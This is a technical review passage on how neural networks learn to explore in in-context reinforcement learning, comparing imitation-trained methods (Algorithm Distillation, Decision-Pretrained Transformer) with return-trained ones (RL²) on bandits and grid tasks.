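# Imitated and outcome-driven exploration in in-context reinforcement learning

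## Exploration within a context window, and two ways to train it

In-context reinforcement learning is a neural network's ability to improve at an unfamiliar task by trial and error while its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed. The network takes as input a record of its actions in the task so far and the rewards that followed, and uses it to choose its next action. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to work from 2016 and credits the name to *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

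In-context reinforcement learning requires exploration, which means taking some actions for the information they yield. Networks have learned to explore in two ways. Some were trained to predict the actions of other agents, while others were trained with reward and came to explore because it earned them more reward. The two methods may differ in how well the resulting exploration works in unfamiliar conditions, and they support different conclusions about what training does to a system.

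### Bandits, regret and two rules for exploring

The simplest task that calls for exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has $K$ arms and $T$ rounds. In each round, the player picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed distribution, but learns nothing about the other arms. The original application was medical trials, where each patient is a round and each treatment is an arm.

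The player wants a high return, meaning the total reward collected. Return alone is a poor measure of skill, since some bandits pay better than others whatever the player does, so researchers usually report regret, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm from the start:

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm chosen in round $t$, and $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm.

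*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The player has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 only five times, with two successes. A greedy player, who always takes the arm with the best average so far, will stay on arm 1, probably for good. Arm 2 is not worth trying again. Arm 3 is harder to judge, because after only five tries its true success rate could still be well above 0.6.

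Suppose arm 3's true rate is 0.8 and a thousand rounds remain. The greedy player then loses 0.2 per round, or 200 in all. If the true rate is only 0.4, trying arm 3 fifty more times loses a total of 10. Exploring therefore looks worthwhile. With five rounds left it does not, because even a discovery would come too late to earn much. The right balance between exploring and exploiting depends on how many rounds remain.

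A crude fix for greedy selection is ε-greedy, which occasionally picks an arm at random. It spends as many of these random tries on the hopeless arm 2 as on the uncertain arm 3. Two better rules are used throughout the literature, both as teachers for networks and as baselines for evaluating them.

UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each arm an optimistic score and picks the arm with the highest. The score is the arm's average so far plus a margin that shrinks the more the arm is tried. In Slivkins's version, the margin is $\sqrt{2 \log T / n}$ for an arm tried $n$ times, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, the three arms above score 0.74, 0.54 and 2.32, so UCB picks arm 3. If arm 3 kept succeeding 40 per cent of the time, UCB would return to arm 1 once arm 3 had been tried about 160 times. An arm can score high because it has a high average or because it has hardly been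 tried, and Slivkins associates the average with exploitation and the margin with exploration. Unless arms tie, UCB always makes the same choice from the same record.

Posterior sampling chooses partly at random. The player starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how good each arm might be, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every reward. In each round, the player draws one plausible success rate per arm from the current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. In bandits this is called Thompson sampling, after W. R. Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. In the example, it picks arms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities, given the record, that each arm is best.

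Trying every arm a fixed number of times and then committing to the one that looks best gives a regret bound that grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. UCB adapts its exploration to the rewards seen so far, which lowers the bound to roughly $\sqrt{KT}$. For a given bandit, UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Agrawal and Goyal (2011) proved the same for Thompson sampling in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*.

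Neither rule is Bayes-optimal, however. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return given the prior and the time left, and Thompson sampling ignores the time left. This lowers its return in short games. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reports average total rewards over a thousand random five-armed bandits. With 10 pulls, Thompson sampling collected 5.7 and a greedy player 6.6. With 500 pulls, Thompson sampling did better, collecting 402.0 to the greedy player's 380.6.

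In many tasks, the agent needs several steps and makes repeated attempts, called episodes. The Dark Room of Laskin and colleagues is a 9 × 9 grid with a hidden goal that stays in place from one episode to the next. The agent starts each 20-step episode in the centre, observes only its own coordinates, and earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the goal. It cannot be sure of finding the goal in fewer than four episodes, since there are 80 squares besides the centre and it can reach at most 20 of them per episode. Once it has found the goal, it can use the record of its earlier search to walk straight there in at most eight steps. Even if the search earns nothing in one episode, it increases the total reward over ten.

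### How behaviour improves while the weights stay fixed

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence as input and produces probabilities for what comes next. This sequence is called the context, and its maximum length is the context window. In the bandit experiments in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026), each item in the sequence is an action and its reward. At the start, the context contains no information about the bandit, so the network's output amounts to a prior over actions. In each round, an action is drawn at random from the output probabilities and the bandit returns a reward. The new pair is then added to the context, while the network itself stays the same.

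A fixed function can learn if its inputs record past experience. UCB uses the same formula in round 1,000 as in round 1, but the tallies that go into it have changed. A transformer that computes something comparable from its context will improve in the same way. Moeini and colleagues' survey presents it as a hypothesis that a single pass from input to output in such networks carries out some learning algorithm, known or unknown. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) lists robot-like embodied agents and locomotion controllers among the systems that adapt with fixed parameters, so the effect extends well beyond bandits.

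An agent can learn from a record of experience without being able to explore. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a transformer trained on randomly generated nine-state tasks to carry out the updates of SARSA, a standard method for estimating how good actions are. With its weights frozen, the transformer then improved its policy on a small grid with a cliff, a kind of task absent from its training, over 100 updates that each used 20 fresh steps of experience. But a hand-written ε-greedy rule gathered that experience, taking a random action one time in ten, so the experiment doesn't show that the transformer learned to explore. Evidence about learned exploration has to come from settings where the network's own outputs determine what enters the context.

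### Predicting actions or maximizing return

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) divides the training methods into supervised and reinforcement pretraining. In supervised pretraining, the network receives a stored record of behaviour up to some point, and training adjusts the weights to make a given target action more probable. Rewards appear in the input but don't affect the scoring, so the network gets full credit for correctly predicting a poor action.

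In reinforcement pretraining, the network acts in many tasks, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its weights towards higher return without being given the right actions. In RL², an early method of this kind, the return covers several episodes of the same new task, so exploration that lowers reward in the first episode can still increase the total return if it leads to higher reward in later ones.

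Imitated exploration is exploration that a network learned by training to predict another agent's actions. Outcome-driven exploration is exploration that a network learned because it raised the return the network was trained to maximize. Because these definitions depend on how the behaviour arose, one network's exploration could be imitated and another's outcome-driven even if both pick the same arms with the same probabilities on every familiar bandit. Experimenters who want to see a difference therefore usually have to change the conditions.

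Outcome-driven exploration does not require a reward for novelty. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) reports that policies trained on a purely greedy objective showed information-seeking behaviour in bandits and grid worlds, provided that the tasks had recurring structure and the agent had a memory.

"Imitation" covers two rather different methods. One is Algorithm Distillation (AD), from Laskin and colleagues, which trains a network to predict the next action in the full learning history of another algorithm, from its early, poor attempts to its final competence. The source algorithms included UCB. These histories contain the source algorithm's exploration, so a network that predicts them well will reproduce it.

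*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which is trained to predict the optimal action in a task from a record of interactions with that task. The interactions may be entirely random. The optimal actions come from a privileged expert, a teacher that knows the hidden facts of the task and so never needs to explore. DPT's training still counts as imitation because DPT predicts another agent's actions, but that agent is not a learner, and none of the target actions is exploratory.

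DPT's exploration comes from uncertainty. When the context contains little evidence about which arm is best, a good predictor spreads its probability over several arms, so sampling from its predictions leads to trying different arms. For the three-armed example above, a perfect predictor with the same prior would output probabilities of 0.82, 0 and 0.18, exactly the choice probabilities of Thompson sampling. Trained networks only approximate this. Chen and colleagues found that rearranging the context without changing its information still shifted DPT's choices, even in networks whose performance closely tracked Thompson sampling.

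The two kinds of training also tend to use different data. Imitation usually relies on stored data, while return-trained networks usually generate their own, but neither has to. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), for instance, uses stored data but trains the network to estimate the value of each action, arguing that copying weak behaviour gives a biased learning signal. A difference between an AD network and an RL² network could therefore come from the training target, the data or both.

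### Why the origin matters

Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. A related claim is that training tends to produce convergent drives, tendencies such as seeking information or resources that would serve most goals. Exploration is a candidate for such a drive, and researchers can study it in small networks with known training histories. If a network explores because its training data recorded agents exploring, the behaviour may be little more than successful copying. If it explores because exploration was rewarded, with no demonstration to copy, the case is closer to what the claim describes. Moeini and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey, in reply to the objection that in-context learners owe their ability to explicit training on data from learning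 agents or experts. They concede that this may be true of supervised pretraining but deny it for reinforcement pretraining, where the network receives no instruction about how to reach good actions. DPT fits neither case well, because it explores even though its training neither used exploration as a target nor rewarded it.

### Robustness and generality

Robustness is one of two properties that need separate measurement. It is how well a network performs when the rewards, the horizon or the histories in its context differ from those in training. Laskin and colleagues tested robustness to changed rewards with a ten-armed bandit. During training, the better rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95 per cent of the time, and afterwards they were under even-numbered arms equally often. A network that had only learned to favour odd arms would do badly after the switch.

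Lee and colleagues point out that a deployed network collects its own context, which may differ from the records it trained on even when the task is the same. An odd early choice then becomes part of the input for every later choice.

Generality is performance on new kinds of task. A new goal square in the Dark Room hardly counts as a new kind, but moving from a simulated four-legged robot to balancing a pole on a cart does, and the survey credits Kirsch and colleagues with a network that managed it. A network can do well on familiar kinds of task without being general. The survey mentions a hypothesis that early return-trained networks may have identified which training task the new one most resembled, then acted as if it were that task. Such a network would explore efficiently among familiar tasks but have no other strategy when none of them closely matched the new one.

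A fall in return after a change of conditions is hard to interpret by itself, because the new tasks may be harder or offer less reward. UCB is not trained, so the change cannot take it outside a training distribution, and its score on the same new tasks indicates how much reward a competent explorer could have collected. Laskin and colleagues report their bandit scores relative to UCB.

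## Learning to explore by predicting another agent's actions

Imitation-trained in-context reinforcement learning began with two methods, AD in 2022 and DPT in 2023. AD trains a model to predict a learner's next action, while DPT trains it to predict the action of an informed expert. Most later methods keep one of these two targets and change the data, the memory or the scale.

### Algorithm Distillation

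Whatever its internal workings, a learning algorithm maps a history of observations, actions and rewards to probabilities for the next action. Laskin and colleagues reasoned that a sequence model could imitate this mapping as it imitates any other behaviour, if the histories it was trained on were long enough to show some learning.

They began by collecting learning histories. They drew many tasks at random, ran a source algorithm from scratch on each one, and recorded all its observations, actions and rewards until it had mastered the task. The source algorithm was UCB for the bandit tasks and A3C, an actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithm, for Dark Room and similar grid tasks. One part of A3C's network, the actor, chooses actions, and another part, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes an action more probable if it turned out better than the critic estimated.

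The transformer trains on stretches of these histories, each long enough to span several episodes, and predicts every action in a stretch from the steps before it. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the actions that the source algorithm took:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n,\,t} \log P_\theta\left(a_{n,t} \mid h_{n,t-1},\, o_{n,t}\right)$$

The sum runs over every task $n$ and every step $t$ of its history. The source's action is $a_{n,t}$, the current observation is $o_{n,t}$, and $h_{n,t-1}$ is the record through the previous step. If the source stepped left, the step adds 0.69 to the loss when the network had given that move a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when it had given it 0.9.

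At deployment, the context starts empty and fills with the network's own actions and their results. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out. The network's input is its own history instead of the source's, and it continues that history as the source would have.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derived what a network with the lowest possible loss would do with a context $x_t$:

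$$\pi(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid x_t)\, P(a_t \mid x_t, M)$$

The ideal network would average the source's actions across the possible tasks, weighting each task $M$ by its probability given the context. When the source is UCB and the context holds the whole history, the weighting makes no difference, because UCB's action depends only on that history. The ideal network is then identical to UCB, including its optimism about arms it has hardly tried.

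### Why the source has to be a learner

Suppose a training sequence covers episodes 50 to 53 of a learner that needs several hundred episodes to master a maze. A network that predicted the actions in episode 53 by copying the average behaviour of the previous three episodes would be wrong wherever the learner had just improved. To predict more accurately, the network has to compute from the earlier episodes both how the learner currently behaves and how the latest rewards will change that behaviour. Laskin and colleagues call the step from current to improved behaviour the policy improvement operator. At deployment its effects accumulate, because the network acts slightly better than it did in the episodes in its context, the better actions are added to that context, and the next predictions start from a higher level.

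The argument shows that modelling improvement lowers the loss, but not that this is the only way to lower it. Later researchers have objected that AD networks may have found a shortcut. The number of training tasks matters. There are 6,561 possible tasks in Dark Key-to-Door, a grid where the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Networks trained on 18 tasks or fewer showed no in-context learning on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and the best networks were trained on 1,212 and 2,424.

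Laskin and colleagues also tested whether the histories needed to contain learning. They trained a comparison network in the same way, with the same long contexts, but only on the trajectories of experts that had finished learning, a method called expert distillation. This network's return stayed flat or fell over hundreds of episodes in Dark Room and a three-dimensional water maze, while the AD network's return rose. On bandits, expert distillation beat random guessing but did not learn reliably.

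Expert distillation mostly fails to improve in context because experts never search. Every training record shows an agent heading straight for the goal, so the network has no examples of what to do when the goal's location is unknown. In a new task it has to wander, and its context soon fills with failed attempts, which the training data lacked. The one exception supports this reading. Expert distillation improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where each episode starts on a random square, and Laskin and colleagues attribute the gain to episodes that happened to start next to the key.

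A further experiment tested whether the networks improve on the performance in their context or only maintain it. Laskin and colleagues filled the context with part of a source algorithm's history on a new Dark Room task, taken from an early, middle or late stage of its learning, and then had each network choose the actions from there. The expert-distilled network roughly maintained the performance in its context. The AD network improved on it until it was close to optimal, and got there sooner when the performance in the given history was better.

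### How much history the network needs

If AD works by modelling improvement, it should fail when the context is too short to show any. To test this, Laskin and colleagues trained versions of AD with different context lengths. In-context learning first appeared when the context held roughly one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. One episode is enough for learning to begin because, early in a new episode, most of the previous one is still in the context. The need for a long context may explain why earlier action-predicting transformers had not shown this kind of learning. Decision Transformer, for example, had used contexts of 10 to 17 steps on Atari games whose episodes last hundreds or thousands of steps.

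The context matters just as much after training, since it is the network's only memory of the task. Ma and colleagues tested this by interrupting a bandit task. The agent pulls arms 50 times, goes through a series of meaningless steps with random actions and zero rewards, and then gets 50 more pulls on the same bandit. AD networks copied UCB well without the interruption, whether their context was short or long. When the task was interrupted, the short-context network lost its record of the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. A long context solved the problem for interruptions of 50 steps, the length used in training, but performance dropped sharply at 100 and 200 steps. Ma and colleagues' own method, which compresses old experience into a small fixed memory, performed about as well as UCB at both of those longer lengths.

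### Learning faster than the source

An AD network can need much less experience than the algorithm that produced its training data. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to how they recorded the histories. Their A3C source ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel on each task, all contributing to the same learning process, and they saved each copy's history separately. If the copies together needed 100,000 episodes to master a task, each history would contain only 1,000 episodes but still show the agent's full improvement. A network that learns to continue such histories improves as quickly as the agent does in a single history, using only its own experience.

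They obtained a similar gain from a source with no parallel copies by thinning its histories. They ran A3C for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks and kept every tenth episode, leaving 200 episodes per task over which performance improved ten times as fast. The network trained on them learned new tasks much faster than A3C did. However, *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that in-context learning becomes unstable when the histories are too sparse. Although AD learned faster in the original experiments, its final returns were slightly lower than those of the source algorithms.

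Both recording methods probably change what the network copies as well as how fast it learns. One of the 100 copies may start heading for the goal because another copy found it, and in a thinned history the discovery may be in one of the nine missing episodes. The record then shows an agent heading for a goal that it never visited earlier in the record. A predictor can do no better at that point than spread its probability over the places where the goal might be. Some of AD's exploration may therefore come from uncertainty about the actions of a better-informed agent, which is the whole basis of exploration in DPT.

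### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

To build a training example for DPT, Lee and colleagues draw a task and collect a context $D$, a record of interactions with that task. They then pick a query state, the situation in which the network must choose an action, and label it with the optimal action $a^*$. Computing the label is often easy because whoever sets up the training knows the task. In their version of Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid, the contexts are 100-step random walks and the query state can be any square. The labels follow the rule of moving up or down until level with the goal, then sideways.

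The network learns to predict the label from the query state and the context. It makes a separate prediction for each partial context $D_j$, which contains only the first $j$ interactions, and the loss adds these up:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \log M_\theta\left(a^* \mid s_{\text{query}},\, D_j\right)\right]$$

The expectation is over tasks, contexts, query states and labels. Because the label is the same for every $j$, the network has to predict the expert's action as well as possible whether it has seen 3 interactions or 300. The target in AD's loss is the next action in the record, whereas DPT's loss uses the record only as evidence about the task and takes its target from outside it.

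A trained DPT network can work from a fixed record, taking the action with the highest predicted probability. Lee and colleagues gave it random walks from Dark Room tasks with new goals. The walks had earned an average total reward of 1.1, while DPT earned 61.5 per episode, so it was not imitating the behaviour in its context. The network can also start without a record and gather its own. It then draws each action at random from its predicted probabilities, and each completed episode is added to the context.

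Used in this second way, DPT explored well. On five-armed bandits it kept pace with UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds.

### Three doors

A small example shows how uncertainty about the label leads to exploration. A prize is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and it stays there. In each round the agent opens one door and gets a reward of 1 if the prize is behind it. The training contexts come from an agent that opens doors at random and may open the same empty door repeatedly. The labels come from an expert that knows where the prize is and always names that door.

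When the context is empty, each of the three doors is the label in a third of the training examples. The network gets the lowest possible average loss, about 1.10, by giving each door a probability of one third. Putting 98 per cent on door 1 and 1 per cent on each of the others would give an average loss of 3.08, because door 1 is the wrong answer two times out of three. Training therefore pushes the network towards probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

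At deployment the agent draws from these probabilities and opens, say, door 1, which is empty. In the training examples whose context showed door 1 empty, the label was door 2 half the time and door 3 the other half, so the network now gives each of those doors a probability of one half. If the next door is empty too, it gives the last door a probability of one. Once the agent finds the prize, the network keeps predicting that door. The agent finds the prize in two rounds on average, while the random agent that supplied the contexts would need three. So the network searches systematically, even though the random agent chose doors without a system and the expert had no need to search.

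The table compares the predictions of an ideal DPT network with those of ideal networks trained in the other two ways. The AD network learns to imitate a learner that opens doors from left to right until it finds the prize and then keeps opening that door.

| Record so far | AD | Expert distillation | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Door 1 | One third each | One third each |
| Door 1 empty | Door 2 | No training examples | One half each for doors 2 and 3 |
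| Doors 1 and 2 empty | Door 3 | No training examples | Door 3 |
| Prize behind door 1 | Door 1 | Door 1 | Door 1 |

Exploring the doors is unusually easy because a single failure rules a door out. Even a network that always took its most probable action would search all three. When rewards are noisy, the network must sample its actions from the predicted probabilities. In the earlier three-armed bandit, where the ideal probabilities are 0.82, 0 and 0.18, a network that always took the most probable action would stay on arm 1 for good, whereas one that sampled would try arm 3 in about one round out of six.

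*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the ideal DPT network as a posterior sampler over whole tasks, which picks one task at random, according to how probable each task is given the data, and takes the action that would be best in it. Lee and colleagues proved this equivalence under idealized conditions. In mazes, the practical version falls short of it because DPT draws a new possible goal at every step, whereas a posterior sampler pursues one for a whole episode. If the goal is equally likely to be above or below, DPT may step up and then back down. The version that Lee and colleagues analyse mathematically avoids this by also giving the network the moves it has already made in the current episode.

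### Expert actions as labels and as context

DPT and expert distillation both learn to predict expert actions, but only DPT explores, because they differ in who produced the actions in the context. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explained why this matters a year before AD appeared.

Ortega and colleagues' simplest case has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert that knows the contents always opens the box with the prize. An observer can therefore infer where the prize is from the expert's choice, and a model trained on many such episodes learns to do the same. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random because it cannot see inside either. Its choice is now part of its context, and in all its training data the chosen box held the prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked. They call this self-delusion.

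The second case, a five-armed bandit, shows how the error blocks exploration. The best arm gives a reward 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A slightly unreliable expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and gets no reward, that result alone divides the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, by three. But the model also treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, which multiplies those odds by six because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. The failed pull therefore doubles the odds.

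In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds each, this model settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, it pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and collected five rewards. Ortega and colleagues then corrected the calculation so that the model treated only the rewards, not its own choices, as evidence. In all three of its runs, the corrected model tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the calculation behind them applies generally.

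The corrected model is a Thompson sampler, and Ortega and colleagues proposed a way to train a network to behave like it. The network acts, the expert says what it would have done in the same situation, and the loss depends on the probability the network gave the expert's answer. They considered getting the same result from stored demonstrations an open problem, because no one can ask a recorded expert what it would have done after a different action. DPT avoids this problem by training on tasks with known solutions, so any situation can be labeled afterward.

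DPT also needs contexts in which each action depends only on what the record already shows, and never on hidden facts about the task. Lee and colleagues call such contexts compliant, and they include random walks and the histories of ordinary learning algorithms. In theory, all compliant contexts that cover the same possibilities lead to the same trained network. Lee and colleagues also trained a version on contexts that deliberately contained extra pulls of the best arm. Given a fixed record, this network behaved like a cautious algorithm that favours well-tested arms. That is the right behaviour if frequent use of an arm is a sign of quality, but the same inference would be mistaken if the network had chosen those pulls itself.

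### Where the exploration comes from

Imitated exploration can have different origins, depending on the data. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the distribution of histories "the critical design variable" for methods like AD.

When the source is UCB, the exploration comes from the optimism that people designed into its formula.

A3C has no such formula. An untrained actor-critic agent chooses almost at random because none of its actions has yet proved better than the others, and the randomness fades as it learns. Laskin and colleagues' source also had a small entropy bonus, an addition to the training objective that slows this fading by rewarding varied action choices. The AD network therefore has to copy mostly undirected wandering that gives way to purposeful movement. In a harder Dark Room, with a 17 × 17 grid and a single reward per episode,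 AD did better with label smoothing, which shifts a little of the target probability from the recorded action to all the others. Laskin and colleagues do not say why this helped, but it may have kept the network trying moves that its source had already given up.

The agent that generates the training histories doesn't have to learn. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) created artificial learning histories with an agent that knew where the goal was. The agent explored only through random moves, and the researchers lowered the share of these steadily from 100% to zero over each history. Networks trained on these histories learned to find new goals in Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door.

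Zisman and colleagues also varied how quickly the noise faded, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Performance in Dark Key-to-Door was best when the noise faded over about 2,000 episodes per task. At 200 episodes the network still learned, but less well, and they suspect that the data contained too little exploration. Performance also fell at 4,000 and 10,000 episodes, perhaps because the improvement was too gradual to show up within one context. An imitator evidently depends on how much exploration its data contains, but it can outperform its demonstrator. In Dark Room, one demonstrator never stopped making random moves and reached only 40 per cent of the best possible return. It scored 6.36, while the network trained on its data scored 14.08. In Dark Key-to-Door, the weakest demonstrator hardly ever got through the door, and the network failed to learn that part of the task.

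These faked histories are not compliant, since the demonstrator's non-random moves reveal where the goal is. Ortega and colleagues' argument implies that the networks should suffer from delusions, yet they learned. This may be because the early part of each history is nearly all noise, so the actions there reveal very little, and because the rewards and positions in a grid are informative enough to correct a wrong belief quickly. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to do little harm when wrong beliefs are corrected quickly.

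DPT's exploration comes from uncertainty about the expert's label. Lee and colleagues tested DPT on ten-armed bandits in which two hidden factors determined every arm's average reward. The contexts came from a Thompson sampler that treated the arms as unrelated. DPT still learned to use rewards from one arm to estimate those of the others, and it explored almost as efficiently as LinUCB, a version of UCB that receives the factors as input. This is the best evidence that DPT's exploration does not come from the contexts, which contained no examples of that strategy to copy.

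The labels need not be optimal either. Lee and colleagues replaced the optimal actions in Dark Room with those of agents trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPT performed about as well. Chen and Paternain (2025), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning Within Trust Horizons*, used random behaviour instead of competent agents to try out actions, and took the most successful actions as labels. On common test tasks, their networks outperformed the best competing method by an average of 135 per cent when gathering their own experience.

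Uncertainty about labels does not guarantee enough exploration. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) argues that DPT networks explore too little because they learn only from a fixed dataset, and it adds a reward-predicting component to pretraining to encourage curiosity. Lee and colleagues' bandit results suggest that DPT can explore enough, but their test bandits closely resembled the training ones, so the network's uncertainty was well matched to the task.

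Results from a larger system leave this question open. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a DPT-style network with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks, from robot control to heating systems and driving. Combining the two ideas above, they took contexts from demonstrators with varying amounts of added noise and used the demonstrators' own actions as labels. On training tasks, the network started with an empty context and improved over successive episodes in most domains. In four of the ten domains, however, it came close to its demonstrators in the first episode, which leaves little need to explore. On 46 new tasks, it did well in several domains when given expert demonstrations in its context, but this doesn't test whether it can find such information itself.

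## Learning to explore from returns

Training on returns makes the actions a network took more or less probable, depending on the rewards that followed. Whether the network learns to explore depends on which later rewards count towards an early action and whether the network can already use what that action reveals.

### RL² and its objective

In RL², Duan and colleagues used an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to slowly adjust the weights of a recurrent network over many tasks. Within a single task, the network learns quickly by updating its hidden state, a running summary of its inputs that serves the same purpose as a transformer's context. At every step, the network receives the environment's new state, its last action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.

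Training consists of trials. Each trial draws a new task, and the network plays $n$ episodes of it. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next but not to the next trial. The objective is the expected return of a whole trial:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{nH} \gamma^{\,k-1}\, r_k\right]$$

Here $M$ is the task, $H$ is the number of steps per episode, and $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ of the trial, with steps numbered continuously across episodes. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Duan and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value.

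In its simplest form, the update follows this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k) \sum_{j \ge k} \gamma^{\,j-1}\, r_j\right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k)$ is the change in the weights that would make action $a_k$ more probable after history $h_k$. The inner sum, which includes every reward up to the end of the trial, sets the size of that change. If a wandering step in episode 1 reveals the goal and the network goes straight there in episodes 2 and 3, the rewards from those episodes strengthen the wandering step. Duan and colleagues used a more stable version of this update, but it credits early actions in the same way.

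In a simple example, a trial consists of ten presses on two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button gives 3 on every press in a quarter of the tasks and nothing in the others, so the first press on it earns 0.75 on average. A network that always presses left collects 10. A network that tries the right button once, stays with it if rewarded and otherwise switches to the left collects 30 in a quarter of the tasks and 9 in the rest, an average of 14.25. The first press on the right is therefore worse than a press on the left when scored by its own reward, but better when scored by the total reward of the trial, provided that the network responds to the result.

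*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore as implicit in this objective. A network that maximized the objective perfectly would be Bayes-optimal.

On five-armed bandits with 100 pulls, RL² collected a reward of 78.7, about the same as the 78.3 collected by an approximation of the Gittins index, a rule that is Bayes-optimal when play never ends and later rewards are discounted. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to predict the index's choices, and it matched the index's score, so the network could represent the better strategy even though reinforcement learning had not produced it.

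RL² was also tested in simulated mazes with a first-person view. On small mazes, the average successful path shortened from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second. The agent occasionally lost track of a target it had already found and searched for it again.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) developed the same approach in parallel in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. In one of their experiments, a network gives up immediate reward to gain information. Each game has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. Nine arms give a reward of 1 and one gives 5, and the position of the best arm changes from game to game. The last arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the arm that gives 5. This informative arm averages 0.55, while a blind choice among the other ten averages 1.4.

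The trained network pulled the informative arm once and the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Thompson sampling tried the other arms one by one until it found the best, which earns 11. It never pulls the informative arm because it plays only arms that might be the best, and the informative arm never is. An ideal DPT network would ignore that arm too, since the expert in its training data would never choose it.

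### Memory, recurring tasks and long-horizon credit

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* proposed three conditions for exploration to emerge from a greedy objective, meaning one without an exploration bonus. Tasks must recur, the agent must have a memory, and training must credit actions with rewards that arrive much later.

To test the conditions, the experimenters adapted Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier actions, observations and rewards. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. Its training data came from random actions, so it had no skilled explorer to copy. The experimenters tested it on three-armed bandits and on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in which reaching the goal after $t$ steps gives a reward of $1/t$.

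The experimenters varied each condition separately. After every episode, a new task replaced the old one with probability $1/n$, so a task lasted $n$ episodes on average. The context length set the agent's memory. A discount factor between episodes, normally 0.9, determined how much later episodes counted. In the table, a random agent scores 0 and an agent that knows the task scores 1.

| Condition | Setting | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
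|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episodes per task | 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| | 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| | 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Context length in tokens | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| | 32 | −0.052 | – |
| Discount between episodes | 0.9 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 0 | no appreciable drop | 0.408 |

With 30 episodes per task, the network outscored Thompson sampling (0.614) and ε-greedy (0.499). Performance collapsed when the context became too short, which happened sooner in Frozen Lake, where episodes take up more tokens.

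The effect of recurrence is harder to interpret. If a task lasts a single episode, an agent has no later episodes in which to use what it learned. Thompson sampling also fell to −0.066 in that setting, although its rule for exploring had not changed. The low score therefore shows that exploration no longer increased returns, but the network may still have been exploring.

In the third condition, the between-episode discount was 0, so the bandit network learned to estimate only the immediate reward of each arm, and training gave no credit for the later benefits of information. Surprisingly, the network's performance hardly changed.

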